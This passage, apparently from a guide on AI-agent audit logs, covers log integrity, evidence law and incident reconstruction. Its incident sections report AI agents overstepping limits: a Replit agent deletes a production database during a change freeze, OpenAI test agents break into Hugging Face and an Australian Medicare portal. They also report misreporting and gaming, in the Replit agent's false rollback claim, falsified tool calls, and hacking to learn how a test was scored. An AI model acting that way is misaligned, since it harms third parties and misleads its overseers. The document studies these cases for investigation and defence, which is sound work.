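Suppose the bicycle maker sues the accounting firm over the missing €48,000. The firm produces a log entry in which the finance director approves the stranger's bank account, but the director denies having done so. The court has to decide how much the entry proves, which depends largely on who would gain if it were false.

Log entries that harm whoever kept them are strong evidence even in an ordinary database, because few firms forge records against themselves. If the firm's log shows that its staff switched off the telephone rule, the bicycle maker can use that entry without asking about hash chains. The approval entry helps the firm, so the bicycle maker has good reason to ask how easily the firm could have invented it.

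### Seven grades of log

The table applies seven kinds of log to the disputed approval. "Against whom" means the party that would find the claim hard to deny.

| Log | Claim it supports | Against whom | Innocent explanation left | Dishonest explanation left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the agent | The agent's software reported an approval | The firm, if the entry harms it | The software treated a timeout as approval | An intruder controlled the agent |
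| Operator's editable log | The database contained the entry when the firm exported it | The firm, if the entry harms it | A faulty data import created it | An administrator inserted it last week |
| Hash-chained | Nobody changed this copy without recalculating the later links | The firm, if it blames one employee's clumsy edit | The entry was wrong from the start | The firm rebuilt the chain |
| Signed by an independent recorder | The recorder's key signed the entry, and the agent had no access to that key | The firm and the supplier of the agent software | The recorder received a wrong input | Whoever runs the recorder signed a false entry |
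| Externally anchored | The entry existed in this form by the date of the anchor | Anyone who says the firm invented it after the dispute began | The entry was wrong from the start | The firm wrote a false entry before that date |
| Attested | Known software wrote the entry from the inputs it received | Anyone who says the firm altered the recorder | The approved software has a bug, or an input was wrong | The firm supplied a false input or broke the hardware's protection |
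| Matched by the other party's own records | Both companies' systems recorded the same approval | Both companies | Both systems copied the same mistake | The companies colluded, or an intruder entered both systems |

A firm can combine these protections, and some leave gaps when used alone. The most recent entries in an attested log can go missing unnoticed if the log has no anchor. Anchoring without attestation doesn't rule out that an altered recorder produced the log.

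Matching records are often the easiest strong evidence to get. The bank's statement of five payments of €9,600 is convincing even without attestation, because the bank kept it separately and gains nothing from a false figure. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a simple way to create matching records, in which each agent also sends its audit records to the other company's store over the connection the two agents already use. The bicycle maker would then have a copy of the approval entry from the day it was made, and could object immediately instead of waiting for a court case.

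But for events that never reach another company, such as the firm's limit check, the firm's log may be the only record.

### Where attestation adds most and least

Attestation adds most when the operator is the suspect and nobody else observed the event. Suppose the firm's log shows that the telephone rule was active on 12 November, but the bicycle maker suspects that managers had switched it off to clear a backlog. The managers had a motive and could have installed a recorder that wrote "rule active" even when the rule was off. A valid attestation report makes such a recorder much less likely, provided the enforcement point runs in the same attested environment and the firm couldn't tamper with the hardware.

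Attestation adds least when the parties disagree about the inputs. If an account number came from a forged email, everyone may agree that the recorder copied it correctly, so proving which recorder was running would not resolve the dispute.

The director's approval lies between these cases. If the recorder received the word "approved" from a web page that the firm controls outside the attested environment, attestation does not show that the director saw the page. A signature made with a key on the director's own phone would be better evidence, because it comes from the person said to have approved. A firm with a limited budget should pay for that signature before attestation.

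### An illustration with probabilities

How much a stronger log changes a conclusion can be put into numbers. All the figures here are invented. Let *p* be the probability that the director approved, judged before anyone looks at the log. If she did, an approval entry appears with probability 0.99. If she did not, an entry appears anyway with probability *q*. Bayes' rule gives the probability that she approved, once the entry is known:

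P(approved | entry) = 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)).

With even odds (*p* = 0.5) and *q* = 0.2, the result is 0.99 / 1.19, or about 83%. With *q* = 0.01, it is 0.99 / 1.00, or 99%.

The value of *q* covers every way an approval entry can exist without an approval. Suppose the 0.2 consists of four separate risks: 0.12 that the firm inserted the entry later, 0.05 that an altered recorder wrote it at the time, 0.02 that the software logged an unanswered request as approved, and 0.01 that someone else used the director's login. Each protection removes only some of these risks, and for simplicity the table assumes that it removes those completely.

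| Protection | *q* | Result from even odds | Result from a 10% starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable log | 0.20 | 83% | 35% |
| Prompt external anchoring | 0.08 | 93% | 58% |
| Anchoring and attestation | 0.03 | 97% | 79% |
| The same, with timeouts logged correctly | 0.01 | 99% | 92% |

Anchoring makes the largest difference here because later insertion was the largest risk. If the bicycle maker thought an altered recorder was more likely than a late insertion, attestation would matter more. Neither can reduce *q* to zero, because both would preserve an approval that came from a stolen login.

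The right-hand column is for a case where other evidence contradicts the log, such as a travel record showing the director was on a flight without internet access. In most civil cases a court decides whether a claim is more likely true than not. The editable log would be enough to meet that standard starting from even odds, but not starting from 10%, so stronger protection matters most when the other evidence contradicts the log. Courts don't normally calculate like this, and the parties would argue about every figure, but to do the calculation each party has to state the explanation it has in mind.

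A missing approval entry is different because its value as evidence depends mainly on how reliably the recorder captures real approvals. With the figures above, a missing entry lowers the probability of an approval from 50% to about 1%, whether *q* is 0.2 or 0.01. If the recorder loses 30% of real approvals, the probability is 23% even when *q* is 0.01. A firm that wants to prove that something did not happen should therefore spend its money on complete logging before attestation.

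### Admissibility and weight in US federal courts

Admissibility is whether a court will consider a piece of evidence, and weight is how far the court believes it. Courts regularly admit ordinary, unattested logs, so attestation mainly affects weight.

A party that offers a log in a US federal court must show that it is authentic, meaning that it is what the party claims it to be. The standard is low, because the party only needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the log genuine. The hearsay rule also restricts the use of statements that people made outside court to prove that the statements are true. Four provisions of the Federal Rules of Evidence matter most for logs:

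| Rule | What it allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 803(6) | Business records, despite the hearsay rule, if someone with knowledge supplied the information at about the time of the event and the business made such records routinely | The opponent may show that the source or method was untrustworthy |
| 901(b)(9) | Authentication by describing a system and showing that it produces an accurate result | Whether the disputed entry is true |
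| 902(13) | A written certificate about such a system from a qualified person, in place of a live witness | Whether the information is reliable |
| 902(14) | A certificate that copied data matches the original, usually because the digests are equal | Whether someone changed the original before copying it |

None of these rules requires a hash chain, a signature or attestation. The qualified person can be the accounting firm's own engineer, but the firm must give the bicycle maker notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

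Entries that software generates without human input generally aren't hearsay, because no person made a statement. An employee's note that she telephoned the supplier is a person's statement, so the firm would need Rule 803(6) or another exception to use the note as proof of the call.

Reported cases suggest that poor certificates cause more trouble than missing cryptography. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the Texas Law Review, examined 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed the rule. The courts found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in 12 of them. In the other seven, they excluded it or should have. In one case, the government offered spreadsheets of encrypted messages with a certificate that did nothing to establish the information's source or reliability. In another, the certificates for a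 delivery truck's location data didn't address the system's accuracy.

Those 19 opinions don't give a success rate for logs in general, because judges rarely write opinions about evidence that nobody challenges. They do show that parties seldom depend on Rule 901(b)(9). Only two of the parties offering evidence had used it, and 13 of the opinions mentioned the simpler option of calling a witness who knows the system. At this stage, an engineer who can explain the recorder clearly may help the accounting firm more than an attestation report. The report could support her testimony by identifying the software, but she would still have to explain why that software records approvals correctly.

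### The fate of proposed Rule 707

In August 2025 the US federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707, which would set a stricter test for some "machine-generated evidence". The evidence would have to meet the reliability standard for experts if a party offered it without an expert and it would count as expert opinion from a human witness.

Many public comments criticized the rule's scope. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that the term, taken literally, covered a computer printout. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, an association of trial lawyers feared the rule would make it harder to use location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit.

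The advisory committee rewrote the proposal on 7 May 2026 but did not send it forward. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the new text, which replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. On 15 October, the committee held a panel of technical and legal experts, where speakers struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software (Baker Botts, *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes*, 2026). The rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, according to the Texas Law Review essay.

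Most entries in an agent's log would probably fall outside the revised rule. For example, "Payment tool called at 09:52" records an event, and a human witness who reported it would not be giving an expert opinion. The rule could apply if the firm offered the email sub-agent's assessment as proof that an invoice was genuine, or offered a language model's summary of who caused the loss.

The draft note to the rule would also make good logs more useful, because it suggests that courts consider which records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. Furman adds that a certificate under Rule 902(13) establishes authenticity but not reliability, so a firm could authenticate the sub-agent's assessment and still fail to get it admitted.

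The committee is holding a separate draft rule on fabricated evidence in reserve. Under that draft, a party claiming that an item was faked with AI would first have to present some evidence for the claim. The party offering the item would then have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than today's. If the director presented such evidence about an approval email, a dated digest from an outside anchor would help the firm rebut it, unless the email was already fake when the firm logged it.

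### Presumptions in the European Union

EU law gives legal effect to some technical protections. The eIDAS Regulation (910/2014, amended by Regulation 2024/1183) covers trust services such as electronic signatures and timestamps. National supervisors grant "qualified" status to providers that meet the regulation's requirements, and each member state publishes a list of its qualified providers.

A qualified timestamp carries a presumption that its date and time are accurate and that the data has not changed since. If the firm obtained one for the approval entry on 12 November, the bicycle maker would have to produce evidence that the time was wrong or the data altered. A court can't reject an ordinary timestamp merely because it is electronic or not qualified, but without the presumption, the firm would have to prove that the time was accurate and the data unchanged.

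The 2024 amendment added electronic ledgers. Records in a qualified ledger carry a presumption that their chronological order is unique and accurate and that nobody has altered them. One or more qualified providers must create and manage the ledger, so neither the accounting firm's own hash chain nor a public blockchain run by anonymous operators qualifies.

A qualified electronic seal, the company equivalent of a signature, carries a presumption that the data is intact and came from the company named. None of these presumptions covers whether the content is true. If the firm invented the approval at 09:50 and timestamped it at 09:51, the court would presume only that the entry existed at 09:51 and has not changed since.

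eIDAS contains no comparable presumption for remote attestation. The regulation does use the word "attestation", but for signed statements about a person or company, such as a professional qualification. A European firm can therefore get a legal advantage from a qualified timestamp that it can't get from an attested recorder, whose value depends on persuading the court.

### England's presumption and the Horizon cases

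English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 instead required prosecutors to show that the computer had operated properly and that nobody had misused it. Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that it served "no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the Commission had ignored experts and misunderstood some of its sources.

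The presumption did great harm in the Post Office cases. Horizon, the accounting system used in Post Office branches from 1999, showed shortfalls that did not exist, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. A sub-postmaster could have rebutted the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records that would have revealed one.

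In 2019 the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that earlier versions of Horizon were unreliable and that bugs had caused false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Parliament quashed the remaining convictions as a group in 2024.

Attestation would have addressed only part of this. An attested copy of Horizon would have signed the false shortfalls, because the approved software produced them. But attestation could have identified the exact version running in a branch, which a defence expert could have compared with Fujitsu's list of known faults. A log that Fujitsu's staff couldn't write to without being noticed would also have exposed the remote changes. Sub-postmasters would still have needed access to that evidence.

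The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames the Post Office convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and notes that changing the presumption can't stop a party from misleading a court. That is true, but the presumption made the missing evidence less likely to be noticed, because the Post Office didn't have to show that Horizon worked until someone else gave a reason to doubt it.

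The ministry asked for views on reform in January 2025. It worried that requiring proof for every device would slow cases, and asked whether the law should treat text messages differently from software-generated evidence. An agent's log would clearly be software-generated, though it may also contain messages that people wrote.

Members of the House of Lords then tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in February 2026 to bring back section 69. Her redrafted amendment of 10 March would have removed the presumption and required court rules to provide a reasonable opportunity to challenge computer evidence. The Conservative peer Lord Keen also supported removing the presumption, citing Horizon and the growing use of AI.

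The government preferred to work through the Criminal Procedure Rules, and one peer complained that this left the presumption in place. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone harmed by a computer error could make a case without proper access to the system. The bicycle maker would face the same difficulty with the accounting firm's log. The bill became law as the Victims and Courts Act 2026, so parties to a criminal case should check both the Act and the current procedure rules before relying on the presumption.

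The dispute over the €48,000 would be a civil case, so changes to the criminal rules wouldn't affect it. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, an officer of the firm can sign a certificate that the log is part of its business records, and the court may then receive it without further proof. The Act also directs courts weighing hearsay to consider whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent matters. A self-interested operator can therefore get its log admitted easily, but the court may still give it little weight.

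### Is attestation worth its cost?

The case against paying for attestation is that courts in all three jurisdictions accept ordinary business records, most records never become the subject of a dispute, and most disputes settle before trial. In the illustration, an editable log already raised the probability from 50% to 83%, which is enough to win a civil case.

Hardware is a small part of the cost of attestation. Jin and colleagues' protected machine cost about $140 a month, but the firm also has to review the recorder's code, update firmware, keep certificates for years and pay an expert to explain the attestation report to a judge. Attestation could even give the other side more to attack, since their expert can cite published methods for forging reports.

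These objections are convincing when an agent works inside one company and its records mainly help the company's staff find faults. The staff have little reason to falsify them, and if they do, the company can examine the machines itself.

They are weaker when the agent acts for another company. The accounting firm then keeps the only record of the checks that protect the bicycle maker's money, and it has a motive to misstate them. Rules that make its log easy to admit help the firm more than its customer, who has to find evidence of a fault inside a system it doesn't control. A customer who can check an attestation report before suing may avoid a long case. The Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to prevent sub-postmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. Attestation wouldn't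 have saved all of that money, but the case shows that challenging an operator's records from outside can be expensive.

The fairest comparison for attestation, though, is with anchoring rather than with an unprotected log. In the illustration with a 10% starting probability, anchoring alone raised the final probability from 35% to 58%, just enough to win, and attestation raised it to 79%. Anchoring is cheap, and in the EU a qualified timestamp adds a legal presumption. Operators should therefore start with anchoring and reserve attestation for decisions that involve large sums, that only they can observe, and that they would benefit from misreporting.

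An operator that plans to cheat won't volunteer for attestation, so its customers have to demand it. The bicycle maker could require it in the contract and add a clause that makes the firm prove that any disputed check took place if it can't produce a valid report for that check. This clause would give attestation a consequence that it doesn't have under the law of evidence. The bicycle maker should also check whether the contract treats the operator's own records as conclusive, as some contracts do.

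## Reconstructing an incident from the records

After an incident, an investigator usually has to work from several incomplete logs. The accounting firm, the bank, the software supplier and the model provider each hold part of the record, with different clocks and deletion dates. The work has eight steps:

1. Preserve the records before they expire.
2. Verify the integrity of each log.
3. Align the clocks.
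4. Join the records across systems.
5. Rebuild the authority and safeguards in force at each moment.
6. Test each action against the rules.
7. Trace responsibility.
8. State the gaps.

An investigator who joins the records before aligning the clocks may conclude that a payment came before an outage when it happened during the outage.

### A payment during an outage

Suppose the bicycle maker has several large stock orders to pay for. With its consent, the accounting firm raises the approval limit from €10,000 to €50,000 in revision 9 of its payment rules. Revision 10 restores the €10,000 limit at 09:00 on 26 November. The enforcement point's stored copy of the rules stays at revision 9 until the next nightly refresh.

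At 14:02:10 the rule server becomes unreachable, and the enforcement point falls back to the stored copy. At 14:03:05 the agent pays €48,000 to a wheel supplier without anyone's approval. The rule server returns at 14:05:00. Four days later the bicycle maker complains that the agent had already paid for those wheels on 25 November. The supplier had billed the same wheels twice, under two invoice numbers.

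### Preserving the records

By the time of the complaint, the nightly refresh has overwritten the stored copy of revision 9. The investigator can recover its contents only if the firm archives old revisions. Other records will expire soon, so on the day of the complaint the firm should ask everyone who holds them to suspend deletion.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies three kinds of information that investigators need. The table applies them to this payment.

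| Information | What to request here | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, tool outputs, written reasoning, requests and decisions | Accounting firm, model provider |
| System documentation and access | Manuals and change logs from that date, the exact model version and settings, access to the same model | Software supplier, model provider |
| Tool information | Version of the bank's interface, error messages, account balance before and after | Bank |

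The model provider may delete its copy first. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under a 30-day limit, the firm would have until 26 December to request the records. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider normally stores nothing, so the firm's own log may be the only copy. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period that can be extended for an investigation, and a longer default for agents that handle money or use people's accounts.

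The investigator should hash each export on receipt, note who made it and when, and work on a copy. Staff should also copy a faulty machine's storage before they rebuild it.

### Verifying the logs and aligning their clocks

The investigator checks each log separately, verifying its links, signatures, sequence numbers and outside receipts. A broken link in one log doesn't discredit the others, but any conclusion that depends on the damaged part needs evidence from another source. Here the recorder's log matches a digest that the firm sent to the bicycle maker at 14:10, so nobody has changed the entries about the outage since then.

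A wrong clock can mislead an investigator even when every log is intact. Suppose the rule server restarted with its clock two minutes slow, and its log showed it answering queries again at 14:03:00, five seconds before the payment. An investigator who trusted that time would wrongly conclude that the €10,000 limit was available and that the supplier's software had ignored it.

An exchange of messages that both machines logged reveals the error. The enforcement point sends its first query after the outage at *t*₁ = 14:05:00.0 and receives the answer at *t*₄ = 14:05:00.6. The rule server logs the query's arrival at *t*₂ = 14:03:00.2 and its own reply at *t*₃ = 14:03:00.4. The difference between the clocks is

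θ = ((*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)) / 2 = (−119.8 − 120.2) / 2 = −120.0 seconds.

The messages took 0.4 seconds in total to travel, so the error in θ is at most half of that, or 0.2 seconds. The rule server therefore returned at 14:05:00, almost two minutes after the payment. This correction applies only after the restart, because the clock may have been right before it.

### Joining the records

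The shared transaction identifier now connects the entries about the payment, and the corrected times put the other events around them:

| Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Rule server | Revision 10 restores the €10,000 limit |
| 14:02:10 | Recorder | Rule server stops answering; enforcement point switches to stored revision 9 |
| 14:03:02 | Recorder | Model requests a payment of €48,000, tx-6127 |
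| 14:03:04 | Recorder | Enforcement point allows tx-6127 under revision 9 |
| 14:03:05 | Bank | Bank accepts the payment with reference tx-6127 |
| 14:05:00 | Rule server (corrected from 14:03:00) | Server answers its first query |
| 14:05:00 | Recorder | Enforcement point returns to revision 10 |

If the bank hadn't kept the identifier, the investigator could match the payment by amount, account and corrected time. The investigator should report such a match as inferred, because two equal payments to the same account within a second would be impossible to tell apart.

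### Testing the payment against the rules

At 14:03:05 the agent had a valid certificate and the finance director's authority, and the enforcement point was still blocking forbidden requests. The outdated rules were the only weakened safeguard. Whether the payment complied depends on which rule the investigator applies:

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stored revision 9: approval above €50,000 | Complied | The payment was €48,000 |
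| Current revision 10: approval above €10,000 | Violated | Nobody approved it |
| Fallback setting: stored rules allowed for up to an hour | Complied | The outage lasted 2 minutes 50 seconds |
| Never pay for the same goods twice | Undecidable from the log | The log holds invoice numbers but no purchase order numbers |

The second and third results conflict only if the fallback setting counts as an exception to the current limit. It may count as one inside the firm, since a manager approved it. But the firm's contract with the bicycle maker requires approval above €10,000 and makes no exception for outages, so the firm broke the contract even though its software followed its settings.

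### What the downgrade record changes

The next table compares three versions of the evidence. In the first, the log is intact and includes the record of the switch to revision 9. In the second, that record is missing and the payment entry reads only "limit check passed". In the third, the record is there, but the log is unattested and the firm could have edited it.

| Party | With the downgrade record | Without it | With an editable, unattested log |
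|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Made one request, which the stored rules allowed | Paid 4.8 times the limit for unknown reasons | May have made earlier requests that the firm deleted |
| Operator (the accounting firm) | Chose a fallback that ignored the new limit | May have used old rules or switched the limit off | May have invented the outage to hide a decision by its staff |
| Software supplier | Is at fault only if the software departed from its documentation | Looks responsible for a failed check | Can't rely on the log to clear itself |

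The investigator can use the record to rule out some explanations for the agent's behaviour. If the enforcement point had held the same request that morning and the agent had repeated it during the outage, the agent might have been exploiting the outage. The log contains no such earlier request, so the agent's mistake was to accept a duplicate bill.

Ezell and colleagues distinguish failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action, which can help explain that mistake. If the search tool never returned the payment of 25 November, the agent couldn't have observed it. If the tool did return it, the agent may have misread it as a payment for different wheels. Investigators can tell these two cases apart from the tool's output, and any written reasoning may help them identify the other kinds of failure. The categories describe an agent's behaviour and don't imply that it thinks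 like a person.

The firm is responsible for the fallback setting, but the log doesn't prove that a working limit would have prevented the loss. A working limit would have required the head of accounts payable to approve the payment, and she might have done so. She never saw the first bill, because revision 9 didn't require her approval for it. The investigator can check whether her screen normally showed earlier payments to the same supplier.

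The software supplier's responsibility depends on what its manual said. If the manual promised that publishing a revision would update the stored copy immediately, the software was defective. If it described a nightly refresh, the firm knew or should have known that the copy could be a day old. The investigator needs the version of the manual that was current on 26 November, because the supplier may have rewritten it after the complaint.

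Without the record, investigators can't tell whether the cause was outdated rules, a limit that an employee had switched off, or a software defect. The first two point mainly to the firm and the last to the supplier, so each company can blame the other. If the payment entry included the rule version, it would show that the rules were outdated, but not why the enforcement point was using them.

**With an editable log**, the downgrade record is suspect, because the firm could have reported an outage to hide that a manager disabled the limit to clear a backlog. The investigator has to look for evidence outside the firm's control. The company that hosts the rule server may have its own record of the outage. The model provider's copy of the model's outputs, if it still exists, would include any earlier payment request that the firm had deleted. The bicycle maker received a digest at 14:10, so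 the firm could have changed the records undetected only in the first few minutes after the outage.

### Stating the gaps

A careful report separates what the records establish from what they only suggest. In this case, the intact log and the bank's record establish that the agent requested the payment and that no one approved it. The payment was probably allowed because the limit was outdated. The records don't show whether the head of accounts payable would have refused it.

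The report should also give the reason for each gap. The firm may never have recorded the event, the record may have expired, or its holder may have refused to hand it over. A refusal can count against the holder, but investigators can usually infer little about anyone's honesty from a record that expired on schedule.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported on X that a coding agent from Replit, whose software builds and runs apps, had deleted his production database during a freeze on changes. The agent told him a rollback would not work, but he then used one to recover the data.

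Bindschaedler and colleagues write that a postmortem of such a deletion must determine which tool call ran, which guardrail evaluated it and whether a person approved it. Lemkin's posts, mostly screenshots of the agent's messages, show that he had forbidden changes. The posts are weaker evidence about any guardrail, because an agent's explanation of its own mistake can be wrong, as this agent's statement about the rollback was. An investigator should check such statements against the database's records.

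### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, identified the attacker as an autonomous agent system, but the company could not name the model behind it. It used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken people days.

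Commercial AI services refused to analyse the log because it contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran an openly available model on its own machines. An organisation that plans to analyse logs with AI should choose and test such a model before an incident.

The attack commands didn't show whose agents had sent them. The source became clear on 20 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their records. According to OpenAI's technical report, its responders had preserved files from an outside storage account and found Hugging Face credentials in them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also come across the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

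OpenAI had earlier clues. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the same type of evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. An alert on 5 July led to the discovery of a compromised internal server. The link to Hugging Face emerged after another alert on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, so a lack of records doesn't fully explain the delay.

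Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that an OpenAI agent took between 9 and 13 July. It recovered them from the agent's logs on a sandbox the agent had used, according to the company's account, which is quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to the reconstruction.

### What outside investigators could check

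METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also covers the agents' written reasoning. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack.

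Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Based on the agents' written reasoning, METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored. Written reasoning can mislead, but here it supported a more specific explanation than the actions alone.

The team's report, published on 26 August, is also unusually open about the weaknesses of its records:

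| Problem | What the team did | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No times for individual actions | Reconstructed them and checked the method against 20 exact times | Small timing errors |
| Incomplete transcripts | Traced 100 random messages back to the actions that wrote them | The transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Falsified tool calls in over 7% of transcripts | Looked for subtle or large-scale cases and found none | Successful falsification might leave no trace |
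| Possible deletion of messages | Searched for successful deletions and found none | The agents had administrator access before OpenAI copied the messages |

The selection of records also mattered. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added 1,196 more, chosen by whether the agent had used the main message board, and the team substantially revised its report. Investigators should therefore ask how a company chose the records it hands over, even when every record is genuine.

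Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the team relied on AI agents and used about $400,000 of computing credits. The agents made errors, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early chart. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the team could not rule out that the model had misled them. Using a different model would have reduced this conflict of interest, but people would still have had to check its work.

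Ezell and colleagues recommend that investigators of serious incidents get access to the model version involved so they can rerun events. METR's team couldn't query the main model because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident. The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's response and the adequacy of its safeguards, so METR's report explains the agents' conduct much better than the company's responsibility.

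### The Australian government portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, during a review of unintended model behaviour, and notified the responsible agency on 10 September. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the access and another 30 to notify the agency.

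The notice went to a general government mailbox and reached the national cyber security centre on 15 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026) dates the first technical conversation between OpenAI and the agency to 22 September, which was 96 days after the access.

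OpenAI was able to find the access in its records almost eight weeks later. In its review, the company found that the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names but no patient records, according to Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*. By late September, the authorities had not established whether the agent had entered three other government websites, or why their own systems had missed the intrusion. Investigators also had yet to determine which files the agent had written to an internal server, according to Diario TI.

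After a delay like this, the affected organisation may no longer have its own evidence. A server that keeps access logs for 60 days would have deleted the entries for 18 June before the agency heard from OpenAI. The agency would have had to rely on the records of the company whose agent caused the incident. An operator that discovers such an access should therefore send the affected organisation the times and addresses involved immediately, even if its review is unfinished.

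### When the logs are missing

If a log is missing, the investigator should first look for copies elsewhere, as Hugging Face did on the sandbox. Sometimes only a text survives, such as a summary that several agents wrote and someone pasted into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to identify which agent wrote each part.

Each agent has a secret key. As the agent's model generates text, the software slightly changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) in a pattern that depends on the key. An auditor who holds all the keys can later calculate how well a stretch of text fits each agent *a*:

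f(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) Σ *x*ⱼ(*a*), for *j* from *t* to *t* + *w* − 1.

Here *x*ⱼ(*a*) measures how well token *j* fits the agent's pattern, and *w* is the number of tokens in the window. The auditor moves the window through the text and looks for points where the best-fitting agent changes.

In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models that guessed from the text alone attributed less than 33% correctly. Older watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, attributed between 74% and 84% correctly, so much of the improvement over guessing comes from watermarking itself.

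A separate test set the harder task of finding the agent responsible for a failure. With agent names in the transcript, three search procedures identified the right agent in 33% to 54% of cases. With the names removed, they succeeded in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases with the hidden marks and in at most 4.2% without them. Even with the marks, they found the exact step that caused the failure in only 4% to 15% of cases. An investigator could use such a result as a lead, but it is far too unreliable to establish blame.

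The firm has to install the marking before the incident, and it needs control over how the model chooses its tokens, which many commercial services don't offer. Heavy rewriting weakens the marks, and the method isn't designed to withstand someone who forges or removes them. It would probably also work poorly on a payment request, which is short and leaves the model little choice of tokens. Nian and colleagues note in *Auditable Agents* that this kind of recovery can't check whether an action followed a policy or repair an altered record. It might identify the sub-agent that wrote "new bill, not yet paid" in a summary of the wheel supplier's invoice, but not the limit that applied when the agent paid the invoice.

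## Meeting legal duties to log, retain, report and disclose

Several laws determine which records an organisation must create, keep and hand over. The newest require little of ordinary business agents. The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, and the American laws on frontier AI apply only to developers of the largest models, so the accounting firm's payment agent falls outside both. It is covered by laws on bookkeeping, personal data and litigation, most of which are older than AI agents.

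### When an agent counts as high-risk in the EU

Article 6 of the AI Act classes a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift, or is itself such a product. The second is when its provider, the company that puts it on the market or into service, intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, managing workers, credit scoring or critical infrastructure. The list is exhaustive and doesn't include paying invoices.

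The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, classify a system by its intended purpose, so an employer can't take a recruitment agent off the high-risk list by adding a human approver. Linked agents count as one system if they serve a listed purpose together. If one agent reads CVs, another scores them and a third drafts the rejections, the employer has to assess all three as a whole.

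The payment agent could therefore become high-risk if its work expanded slightly. The table shows how the draft would apply to some tasks the accounting firm might add.

| Task | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paying suppliers' invoices | No | Annex III doesn't list it |
| Checking whether a corporate customer can pay | No | The agent assesses a company, not a person |
| Scoring a private person's application for a consumer loan | Yes | Annex III lists credit scoring of individuals |
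| Flagging forged documents in loan applications | No | The Act exempts the detection of financial fraud |
| Sending approval requests to whichever employee has answered fastest in the past | Probably | The agent allocates work by individual behaviour |
| Sending approval requests to whoever is on duty | No | Availability is a neutral criterion |

The Commission doesn't regard software as monitoring employees if the employer uses it only to meet legal duties, such as logging transactions. But if the firm has an AI system rate the head of accounts payable from her response times in the approval log, that system is on the list.

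If a supplier presents a general-purpose agent as suitable for any office task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the agent as intended for those uses too. An exclusion in the terms of service doesn't help if the supplier's advertisements show the agent ranking job applicants.

A listed system can still fall outside the high-risk class under Article 6(3), for example if it only performs a narrow procedural task and doesn't profile people. The guidelines aren't binding. A company that relies on the May draft should check whether the Commission has adopted a final version.

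### Logging and retention under the AI Act

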